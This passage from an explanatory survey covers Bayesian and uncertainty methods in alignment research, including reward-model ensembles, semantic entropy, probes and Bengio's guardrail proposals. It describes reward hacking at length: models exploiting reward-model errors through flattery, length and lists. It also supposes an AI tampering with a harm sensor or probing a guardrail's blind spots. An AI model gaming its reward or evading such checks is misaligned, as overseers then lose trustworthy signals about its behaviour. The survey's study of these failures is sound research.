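The seminar's participants were sympathetic to Bayesian methods. Of the 38 listed, about 30 worked at universities or research institutes, and none came from a carmaker. Their account of what engineers in industry want is therefore second-hand, but their concessions about Bayesian methods are more credible because they favoured those methods. They regarded uncertainty estimates as a key benefit of the Bayesian approach, yet admitted that other methods can sometimes provide them. Fortuin and colleagues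 go further in their summary, saying that non-Bayesian methods seem to be solving problems that Bayesians had once hoped to solve, and that inflated expectations have led researchers to overlook simpler options.

One of those options is conformal prediction, which adds a margin of error to the predictions of any trained model. Suppose a network predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. An engineer tests it on 99 patients who were not in the training data, sorts the 99 errors by size and takes the 90th smallest, say 3 days. For a new patient, the program reports its prediction plus or minus 3 days. This range contains the right answer at least 90% of the time on average, however badly the network fits, provided the new patient comes from the same population as the 99.

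The guarantee depends on that condition. Papamarkou and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods do not need it, because they can model how data depend on time and place. This is an advantage in principle, but a Bayesian network relies on its prior and its approximation instead, and neither comes with a guarantee for a new hospital. An engineer who has to defend a number to a safety reviewer can explain 99 patients and a sorted list much more easily than a prior and an approximation.

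Participants considered the unique benefit of the Bayesian approach to be updating a model with new data without retraining it completely. Emtiyaz Khan, one of the organisers, wanted the field to concentrate on such problems, partly because the enormous resources behind modern AI favour monopolies. A developer might well pay for a model that learns continually because it would save training costs, but such a model could still make errors without any warning.

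## 2017–2026: Ensembles of reward models in alignment training

Since 2017, alignment researchers have applied ensembles to reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. As in Gal's 2016 work, the idea is that if several models disagree about an answer, the score is probably unreliable. This use also avoids most of the extra computation that ensembles usually require, because a developer can discard the reward models once training ends, and answering users' questions then takes no extra passes.

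### From comparisons to a reward

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually choose the better of two. A reward model turns such choices into a score. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a number $r(x, y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, is that the probability of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

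$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}.$$

If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73. Training adjusts the weights to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 0.73, so the comparisons determine the differences between scores but not their absolute level.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning changes the language model $\pi$ to maximise

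$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x, y)\bigr] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage. The second term penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose a language model generates 1,000 answers that all deserve a score of 5, and the reward model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score would be about 8.2, and the extra 3.2 would be entirely error. With ten answers, the highest score would be about 6.5. A harder search for high scores therefore favours overrated answers more strongly.

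Reinforcement learning has the same effect. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use the known solution to the objective above,

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\lambda},$$

to show that errors in the reward have an exponential effect. If the reward model overrates one of two equally good answers by 1 point, the odds of that answer rise by a factor of $e^{1/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$ this is 2.7, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ it is about 22,000.

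The reward model also has to score answers unlike those in its training data, because the language model keeps changing. Past a certain point, the reward continues to rise while the quality of the answers falls, a form of reward hacking known as over-optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, lists repetitive, overly long and stylistically exaggerated answers among the results. A large $\lambda$ limits over-optimisation by keeping the model near its starting point, but it also limits the improvement.

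### Disagreement as a guide to what to ask

The first ensembles of this kind were meant to save human effort. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between pairs of video clips, each a second or two long. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

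"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of people's comparisons between video clips, and used the average of their normalised scores as the reward. To choose the next comparisons, the program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most. In theory, people's answers on these pairs would teach the reward model most.

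To test whether choosing questions by disagreement among the reward models helped, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents with randomly chosen questions. Choosing by disagreement was not reliably better, and they report that in some tasks it "actually impairs performance". Two other researchers later summarized the method as having used human comparisons more efficiently in around three quarters of the tasks.

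The same experiment showed more clearly that the reward model captured only part of the goal when all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Asking people about the agent's current behaviour exposed such errors, and this does not require an ensemble.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether uncertainty estimates could help choose the comparisons used to train a reward model. They copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random final layer and trained all of its weights on a different random half of the comparisons. The models predicted which of two summaries of a Reddit post people would prefer. For each of 4,096 questions, the program drew 16 comparisons and picked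 one. They tried picking the comparison on which the ensemble disagreed most, picking the one about which a model was least confident, and using a version of Thompson sampling. None of these methods was significantly better than picking at random.

Gleave and Irving then checked whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault. They trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth, then trained ensembles on a sample of that model's labels so they could measure each ensemble's error exactly. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement among its members was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for three members and 0.36 for 42, so disagreement accounted for at most 13% of the variation in error.

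They suspected that the ensemble members were too similar, a common weakness when all of them are adapted from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning works with little data only because the copies stay close to that model. They suggested pretraining several smaller models instead. They had tested only summaries, where random choice may be hard to beat, but more recent results elsewhere are not much better. *LEMUR* (2026) found only a modest gain from asking about the most uncertain pairs in simulated control tasks, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports another negative result for selection by disagreement.

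### Lowering the reward where members disagree

An ensemble can also change the reward itself. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of the members: their mean, the lowest score, and the mean with a penalty for variance,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i - c \cdot \mathrm{Var}(r_1, \dots, r_k).$$

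A closely related rule subtracts one standard deviation from the mean. The table applies all four to two invented answers, with $c = 0.5$.

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0, 7.1, 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| B | 9.5, 9.0, 4.0 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.0 |

The mean ranks B higher, and the other three rules rank A higher. If B contains a trick that wrongly raises its score from two of the reward models but not the third, the cautious rules remove most of the incentive to use it. But they also reject B if it is an excellent answer that the third model underrates.

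Coste and colleagues used a set-up from Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human raters so that researchers can measure the true reward of any answer. The gold model had 7 billion weights, and the reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same 46,000 prompts with different random seeds. In half of the experiments, the researchers reversed a quarter of the gold model's choices to roughly match how often human raters disagree.

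They first optimised by generating up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest combined score. Ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when labels were noisy.

With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it unless the researchers also added a small penalty for moving away from the starting model ($\lambda = 0.01$). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which substantially reduced the final score. With noisy labels, the variance between members rose about 2.5-fold during training when the reward was the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Optimisation was therefore moving towards answers that some members overrated,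 and the variance penalty largely stopped this.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these rules are special cases of one formula. If $p(r \mid x, y)$ is a distribution over possible rewards for an answer, the cautious reward is

$$\tilde{r}(x, y) = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr].$$

This approaches the mean score as $\beta$ grows and the lowest score as $\beta$ approaches zero. In between, it is approximately the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance, so $\beta = 1$ corresponds to $c = 0.5$. At that setting, the full formula gives answer B a score of 5.1, while the approximation gives 4.4. The formula is a clear way to use a good posterior over rewards, but an ensemble supplies only a few samples, which may all be wrong in the same way.

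### Errors that every member shares

Suppose a third answer, C, flatters the user and is otherwise mediocre. If the three reward models all overrate flattery, they might give C scores of 9.0, 9.1 and 8.9. Its mean is 9.0, its lowest score is 8.9 and its variance is almost zero, so there is almost no disagreement to penalise and every rule in the table ranks C above A and B.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research found this problem in practice in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Following Gleave and Irving's suggestion, they pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, with different random seeds, at each of three sizes up to 3 billion weights. For each task, they fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. They could then compare ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining with ensembles whose members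 differed only in fine-tuning.

Eisenstein and colleagues first had to correct for the fact that training on comparisons does not fix the absolute level of a reward model's scores. One member of an ensemble might score two answers 2 and 1 while another scores them 12 and 11. Both members prefer the first answer by the same margin, but a measure based on raw scores would show a large disagreement. They added a small penalty on the square of the sum of each pair's scores, which keeps every member's scores centred near zero.

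The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to the training data, but differences appeared once they were used for optimisation. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, including in giving high scores to answers that models from other runs scored lower.

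For summaries of Reddit posts, the team measured how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original language model. With 3-billion-weight reward models, summaries chosen by a single model won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for an ensemble with different pretraining seeds. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also over-optimised least often during reinforcement learning. Diversity in pretraining therefore helped, as Gleave and Irving had predicted.

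The rule for combining scores mattered less. The plain mean usually worked as well as any other rule, or nearly so, although the cautious rules were slightly ahead for smaller models on one task. Much of the benefit in these experiments therefore came from averaging out errors, and penalising disagreement added little. Abe and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about image classifiers.

Even the most diverse ensembles missed some errors. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims contains fewer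 mistakes. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to distance from the training data. Ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases, but far from the training examples they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and optimisation pushes answers into those regions. The researchers suggest dropout sampling may have the same weakness.

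Eisenstein and colleagues reported more pessimistic results than Coste and colleagues, partly because the two teams defined ground truth differently. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models on choices made by the gold model, then used the same gold model to judge the results. If it overrated flattery, their experiment would have counted flattery as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues used human choices and checked their results with a second judge, a language model that had not been trained on the same preference data. They found more over-optimisation with the second judge than with the first.

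Reward models can share errors because raters prefer confident answers, and a preference for flattery would have the same effect. More pretraining runs would not correct these errors. Neither would an exact posterior over the weights, because it would become more certain that raters like flattery as the data accumulated. The important uncertainty is whether the raters' choices reflect what the developer wants, and comparisons alone contain no information about that. Lists are a different case because the raters in the data showed no clear preference for them.

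Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple prove a general version of this limit. As the number of reward models $n$ grows, a language model trained on their mean score approaches one trained on the members' expected score, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Errors shared by all the members remain, as they did in the ensembles trained on repeated text. If every member adds 2 points for flattery and $\lambda = 0.5$, the odds of a flattering answer rise by a factor of about 55, however many members there are.

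Building an ensemble from different families of language models should produce more variety than changing the random seed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained both on the same preference data. An ensemble of the two might therefore expose biases that only one of them has.

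But this kind of variety has also failed. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to solve school maths problems, using a reward based on the probability that four models assigned to the solution being correct. One was the model in training, and the other three came from different families. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the combined reward kept rising. The reward averaged the four judgments without penalising disagreement, so a more cautious rule might have done better.

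### Many small heads on one model

Recent work has mostly gone in the opposite direction, towards ensembles whose members share almost all their parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three small output layers (heads) on one shared language model performed about as well as three complete reward models. This makes ensembles practical with much larger reward models, but the heads also share any error in the underlying model.

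*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compared four inexpensive ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty: an ensemble of heads, an ensemble of low-rank adapters, MC dropout, and a Bayesian final layer. The Bayesian layer is a small version of MacKay's method. A frozen language model converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers $z$, the reward is $\theta^\top z$, and only $\theta$ has a posterior, a Gaussian whose covariance is $H^{-1}$. The uncertainty of a reward is then

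$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda_0 I,$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons and $\lambda_0$ is the precision of the prior. If 99 comparisons have differed by one unit in some direction and $\lambda_0 = 1$, then a unit step in that direction has an uncertainty of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. In a direction in which no comparison has differed, it is 1. Unlike an ensemble, this method cannot become confident in an untested direction by accident. It can still miss a danger if the frozen model represents a strange answer much like an ordinary one.

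The Bayesian layer scored best in most settings on a measure that combines accuracy with justified confidence, but an ensemble of heads beat it on one of the three training datasets. The size of the language model, and whether it had already been trained as a reward model, mattered more than the method of estimating uncertainty. The study did not use the estimates in reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether any of the methods prevents reward hacking.

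Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), also at ETH Zurich, returned to the original purpose of ensembles, which was choosing what to ask. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, 30 language models answered each prompt, and an ensemble of small heads on a frozen model estimated the quality of every answer, with an upper and a lower bound. A selection rule then picked two answers for comparison, and a large language model rated them. The table shows how much training on the resulting data improved a language model's average score on four benchmarks, which started at 0.506, and a reward model's score on another, which started at 0.290.

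| How the program chose the two answers | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Random draws from the estimates, keeping the best and the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always one small and one large model of the same family | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain comparisons worked worse than choosing at random for the language model, and only slightly better for the reward model, by a margin that Melikidze and colleagues regard as noise. The successful rules selected pairs in which one answer was probably much better than the other. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen this way produced better language models than training on 60,000 random ones. The ensemble's bounds helped to find such pairs, but the main comparison doesn't include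 a rule that uses the predicted gap alone, so it is unclear how much the uncertainty estimates contributed. The method in the last row, which used no estimates, had the best result for the language model but the worst for the reward model.

### Whether laboratories use them

Monteiro Paes and colleagues call ensembling a "widely used practice", but they cite only research studies for this and name no company that does it. *RewardUQ* instead notes that most approaches rely on a single reward estimate. None of these studies identifies a released model whose developer penalised disagreement between reward models, though companies publish too little about their training to rule it out. The extra computation is again a weak explanation for low adoption, since small heads add almost none to a reward model. A likelier reason is that a better starting model or new preference comparisons can remove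 errors that an ensemble leaves in place.

The nearest documented case is a related method, which merges several trained reward models into one by averaging their weights. Google's technical report on Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models released in March 2025, mentions reward models made this way. Merging keeps some of the benefit of an ensemble, but the merged model gives each answer only one score, so the developer can no longer see where the original models disagreed.

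## 2021–2026: Other Bayesian ideas still used or proposed in alignment research

Alignment researchers also still use or propose Bayesian ideas that don't require an ensemble or a distribution over a deployed model's weights. Some estimate a language model's uncertainty from repeated answers or from its internal activity. Others sample weights from a posterior to study how a network develops during training, rather than to make predictions. Yoshua Bengio wants to build AI systems that apply Bayes' rule to hypotheses about the world.

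### Entropy over meanings

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so variation in wording is a poor guide to its uncertainty about the answer. In 2023 Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy, which measures variation in meaning instead.

A program first asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A second model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. "She was born in Lyon" implies "She was born in France", but not the reverse, so these go into different groups. Finally, the program computes the entropy over the groups,

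$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$.

Suppose the program asks ten times where a little-known scientist was born and gets ten differently worded answers. Five mean Lyon, three Geneva and two Turin. The entropy over wordings is $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits, and the entropy over meanings, or semantic entropy, is 1.49 bits. If all ten answers meant Lyon, the entropy over wordings would still be 3.32 bits, but the semantic entropy would be zero.

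Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of language models and question sets in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They measured the probability that a random wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. Random scores would give 50%. Semantic entropy averaged 79%, compared with 69% for entropy over wordings and 70% for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

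Semantic entropy keeps the entropy and repeated draws of the Bayesian approach, but every draw comes from the same weights, so it cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. For example, "Name a river in France" has many correct answers, and a model that knows them all may still have high semantic entropy. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of such methods, note that the usual way of separating the two requires a distribution over the model's parameters, which outsiders often cannot access.

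Semantic entropy, like the majority vote over 40 maths solutions, cannot reveal an error that the model always makes. If the scientist was born in Lille but the model learned "Lyon" in pretraining, the semantic entropy will be zero, just as it would be for a correct answer that the model always gives. Farquhar and colleagues limited their claims to arbitrary errors, which change from one answer to the next.

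### Internal activity and stated confidence

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as its input. The simplest kind computes a score $v^\top h + b$, where $h$ is the list of numbers at one layer, $v$ is a list of learned weights, and $b$ is a constant. Researchers train the probe on questions where they know whether the model answered correctly. Once trained, it needs only one answer from the model.

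Liang and colleagues argue that a model's internal activity contains at least as much information as its sampled answers. That activity determines the probabilities of the next word, which determine how often each meaning appears, and each step can only lose information. They illustrate this with a maths question put to a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Its sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, so semantic entropy was low, but its internal activity was close to a pattern associated with uncertainty. A probe can therefore catch some errors that sampling misses.

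A probe will not catch every false answer, because the model's internal activity may look the same for a firmly learned falsehood as for a fact. Probes also depend on their training examples. In 2024 Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that a model's activity sometimes encoded the right answer even though the model consistently gave a wrong one. But their error detectors failed to generalise from one dataset to another, so an engineer who trains a probe on history questions has little assurance that it will work on medical ones.

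With suitable training data, probes can now do better than semantic entropy. In 2025 Oscar Obeso and colleagues trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations in long answers. For Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, the probe ranked an invented item above a genuine one 90% of the time, compared with 71% for semantic entropy. The probe learned from labelled mistakes and required no posterior.

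A still simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is. Liang and colleagues report that language models tend to be overconfident, but training can reduce this. In 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues trained models with a reward of

$$c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. If the answer has an 80% chance of being right, stating 0.8 gives an expected reward of 0.64, while stating 1 gives 0.60. In general the best choice is to state the true probability $p$, which gives $p^2$, so the model also gains from finding answers that are more likely to be right. The method made the models much better calibrated without reducing their accuracy, including on datasets outside the training data. The squared term is the Brier score for a yes-or-no outcome. Deep ensembles also used a proper scoring rule in training, and this part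 of their recipe never depended on having several networks.

These results are hard to compare. According to Liang and colleagues, most studies test only whether an uncertainty score predicts correct answers, often without defining what counts as correct. One study may require an exact match with a reference answer, while another accepts any answer with the same meaning.

### Sampling around a trained network

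Researchers in singular learning theory use a posterior to measure a network rather than to make its predictions. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for models, such as neural networks, in which many weight settings give the same function. Its central measure of a trained network is the local learning coefficient, which Edmund Lau and colleagues showed how to estimate in 2023.

Let $w^*$ be the trained weights and $L(w)$ the average loss. Consider all nearby settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher than the loss at $w^*$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weight space that they fill. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

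$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

apart from a factor that changes more slowly. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. For a single weight with loss $w^2$, the allowed range is $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$ wide, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With the flatter loss $w^4$ it is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ wide, so $\lambda = 1/4$. If $d$ weights all matter in the ordinary way, $\lambda = d/2$. In a neural network, many changes to the weights hardly affect the output, so $\lambda$ is usually far smaller.

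A low coefficient means that a solution occupies a lot of weight space, which matters because Bayes' rule favours such solutions. Watanabe proved that for $n$ examples, the evidence from the region around $w^*$ satisfies approximately

$$-\ln p(D) \approx nL(w^*) + \lambda \ln n.$$

MacKay used this quantity to compare networks, except that $\lambda$ now replaces half the number of weights as the measure of complexity. With a million examples, $\ln n$ is about 13.8, so raising $\lambda$ by 50 adds about 690 to the right-hand side. The more complex solution then has the higher posterior probability only if its average loss is lower by more than about 0.0007.

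To estimate $\lambda$, one draws weights from a posterior restricted to the neighbourhood of $w^*$,

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-n\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\ln n},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strongly the second term pulls the samples back towards $w^*$. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\bigr).$$

With a million examples, $n\beta$ is about 72,000. If the sampled weights have an average loss 0.001 higher than the trained network's, the estimate is about 72. The posterior is hot, with a temperature of 13.8, whereas the researchers who wanted better predictions had cooled theirs. The usual sampler takes ordinary training steps on small batches of data and adds random noise to each step.

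In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient at many points during the training of a two-layer language model with about three million weights. They divided the training into five stages at the points where the estimate levelled off. Separate tests showed that the model's behaviour changed with these stages. It first learned which words often follow one another, then longer common phrases. Later it formed induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it then. During the third stage the estimate fell slightly as the loss fell, so by this measure the model became simpler as it improved. Researchers hope that such measurements could eventually reveal when a model acquires a new ability, perhaps a dangerous one, even if nobody has a test for it.

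The accuracy of the estimates is less certain. They have worked on networks with up to 100 million weights, but only in tests on networks without nonlinear units, for which the true coefficient is known. Nobody knows the true values for a language model. The theory also assumes that $w^*$ is a minimum of the loss, which is not the case for a network halfway through training, and the results depend on the step size and on $\gamma$. In 2025 Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland noted that the usual convergence proofs for such samplers rely on assumptions that probably fail for neural networks, though they found that the samplers still gave useful local information about large test networks.

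Changes in the estimate may therefore be more trustworthy than its absolute value, but even a reliable change would not identify what the network had learned. Researchers needed other tests to find the induction heads in the language model.

### Refusing an action if a plausible theory predicts harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, return to the idea of acting cautiously under uncertainty, but their hypotheses are theories of how the world works. Each theory $i$ has a posterior probability $P(i \mid D)$ and predicts the chance that a proposed action will cause harm. A guardrail, which is a program that checks actions before they happen, ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if

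$$P(i \mid D) \ge \alpha \sum_{j \le i} P(j \mid D),$$

where the sum covers that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail refuses the action if any theory that it has kept predicts a chance of harm above a set limit.

The table applies this to four invented theories, with $\alpha = 0.08$ and a limit of 10%.

| Theory | Posterior | Posterior divided by running total | Kept | Predicted chance of harm |
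|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | Yes | 0.1% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.29 | Yes | 0.2% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.11 | Yes | 20% |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | No | 90% |

The guardrail blocks the action because of theory C. A Bayesian average over all four theories gives a 6.6% chance of harm and would allow the action. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the guardrail would keep only theories A and B and would also allow it.

The rule guarantees that if $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, where $P(i^*)$ is the prior probability of the true theory $i^*$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the highest harm estimate among the kept theories is never below the true chance of harm. Because the true theory generates the data, the probability that its posterior ever drops below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. As long as the posterior doesn't drop below that level, it exceeds $\alpha$. The running total cannot exceed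 1, so the guardrail keeps the true theory.

This holds at every point in time and does not require new data to resemble the old, which is an advantage over calibration on held-out data, provided that the true theory already describes how the world will change. The rule can also handle a problem that the reward-model ensembles could not solve, in which no amount of data separates what people want from what they record. Suppose one theory predicts actual harm and another predicts only what a sensor records as harm. While the sensor works, the data cannot distinguish them. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail keeps both theories, so it can block an AI's first attempt to tamper with the sensor.

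The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero, the guardrail must compute the posterior exactly, and someone must supply data about what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a game in which all three conditions could be met. An agent chose among ten actions, and the episode ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. There were 1,024 possible theories of the rewards, all equally probable at the start.

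With $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also most rewards. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate settings performed much like the ordinary Bayesian average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guarantee with $\delta = 0.05$ requires $\alpha$ below 0.00005, a very cautious setting.

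Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, explosions were frequent when the limit on the probability of harm was 10% per action. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one is 93%, so limiting the risk of each action does not by itself limit the total risk.

### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a whole AI system based on Bayesian principles, called the Scientist AI. It would estimate the probability that statements are true but would have no goals of its own. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares the system to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

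*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in detail. Before training, a program would rewrite the data to separate facts from claims. For example, a web page asserting that the Earth is flat would become a true statement that a certain source made this claim on a certain date. Whether the Earth is flat would become a hidden variable, and the predictor would have to estimate its probability from all the evidence. This should teach the predictor to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world, so the predictor should have no incentive to manipulate anyone.

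The first planned use is as a guardrail for other AI systems. For each output, the predictor estimates how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. The guardrail blocks the output if the increase reaches a threshold. Because the guardrail uses the posterior's overall estimate rather than the most pessimistic plausible theory, it should block fewer harmless actions than the 2024 rule.

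The safety argument concerns training that produces a predictor that consistently understates harm. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and $C$ the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. Then

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

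If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The inequality is easy to prove, so the argument depends on whether $C$ and $R$ are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice.

To explain why $R$ should be small, the paper describes a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users before serious harm results. If 1% of predictors make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$. The paper calls this figure illustrative, and its theorem does not assume independence. Independence is doubtful because one blind spot, such as a failure to recognise gradual manipulation, could cause all 10,000 errors. Reward models trained separately on the same preferences shared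 errors in this way. The paper concedes that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors lie in directions of weight space that barely affect the loss.

### Priors and inference again

The theories in these proposals are statements that people can understand, which answers the objection raised at Dagstuhl that few people have beliefs about a single weight. The proposals still face other earlier difficulties, though in a new form.

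A common choice of prior assigns a probability of about $2^{-k}$ to a theory that takes $k$ bits to write down. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits, the 2024 guarantee with $\delta = 0.05$ requires the cut-off $\alpha$ to be below about $5 \times 10^{-303}$. A rival theory might agree with the true one except that it predicts a disaster from a particular harmless action. If this exception takes 20 more bits and nobody has ever tried the action, the rival's posterior is about a millionth of the true theory's. That is far above the cut-off, so the guardrail keeps the rival and refuses the action. It would do the same for any untried action for which someone could write a similar exception.

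If $\alpha$ were raised enough to drop the rival theory, the guarantee would no longer hold for any true theory longer than about 15 bits. Gelada and Buckman had used the same reasoning against Bayesian neural networks. Bengio and colleagues listed overcaution among their open problems in 2024 and suggested that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions.

The Scientist AI avoids this extreme caution by using the posterior's overall estimate, but its safety then depends more directly on whether the prior gives enough weight to real dangers. The 2026 paper defines safety relative to the posterior, not the truth, and states that its theorems do not settle whether the data are sufficient for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards.

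The other difficulty is inference, because nobody can compute a posterior over all theories expressible in language. The plan is to train a neural network to estimate it, using ordinary weights with no posterior over them. Bengio and colleagues describe fast predictions from neural networks as potentially "brittle out of distribution". They propose a slower mode in which a second model generates explanations and the predictor averages over them. They also want the system to abstain when its approximation error may be large. That requires detecting when the approximation is poor, which Bayesian neural networks were supposed to do. An AI under the guardrail's control could also search for actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates, just as language models can exploit errors in reward models.

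Defenders can reply that a guardrail needs a posterior only accurate enough to tell whether a risk is above or below a threshold. Its designers can also set thresholds with a wide margin. Their theorem also makes claims that experiments could refute. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar loss, for example with the same kind of noisy sampler that estimates the local learning coefficient. Finding many would show that $R$ is not small, but a failed search would not prove that $R$ is small.

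None of this had reached a product by late 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls its safety case a formal argument resting on assumptions. The program that would separate facts from claims existed only as a list of requirements. The design also calls for training the predictor from scratch rather than from an existing language model, which would require a great deal of computation. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and test the core components.

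*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero then had about 40 staff and had not decided what its eventual product would be. Its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models. In late November, the results listed on LawZero's research page were papers. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published the same month, gives 2027 as the planned date for demonstrating the first working products.

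### Teaching a model to update its beliefs

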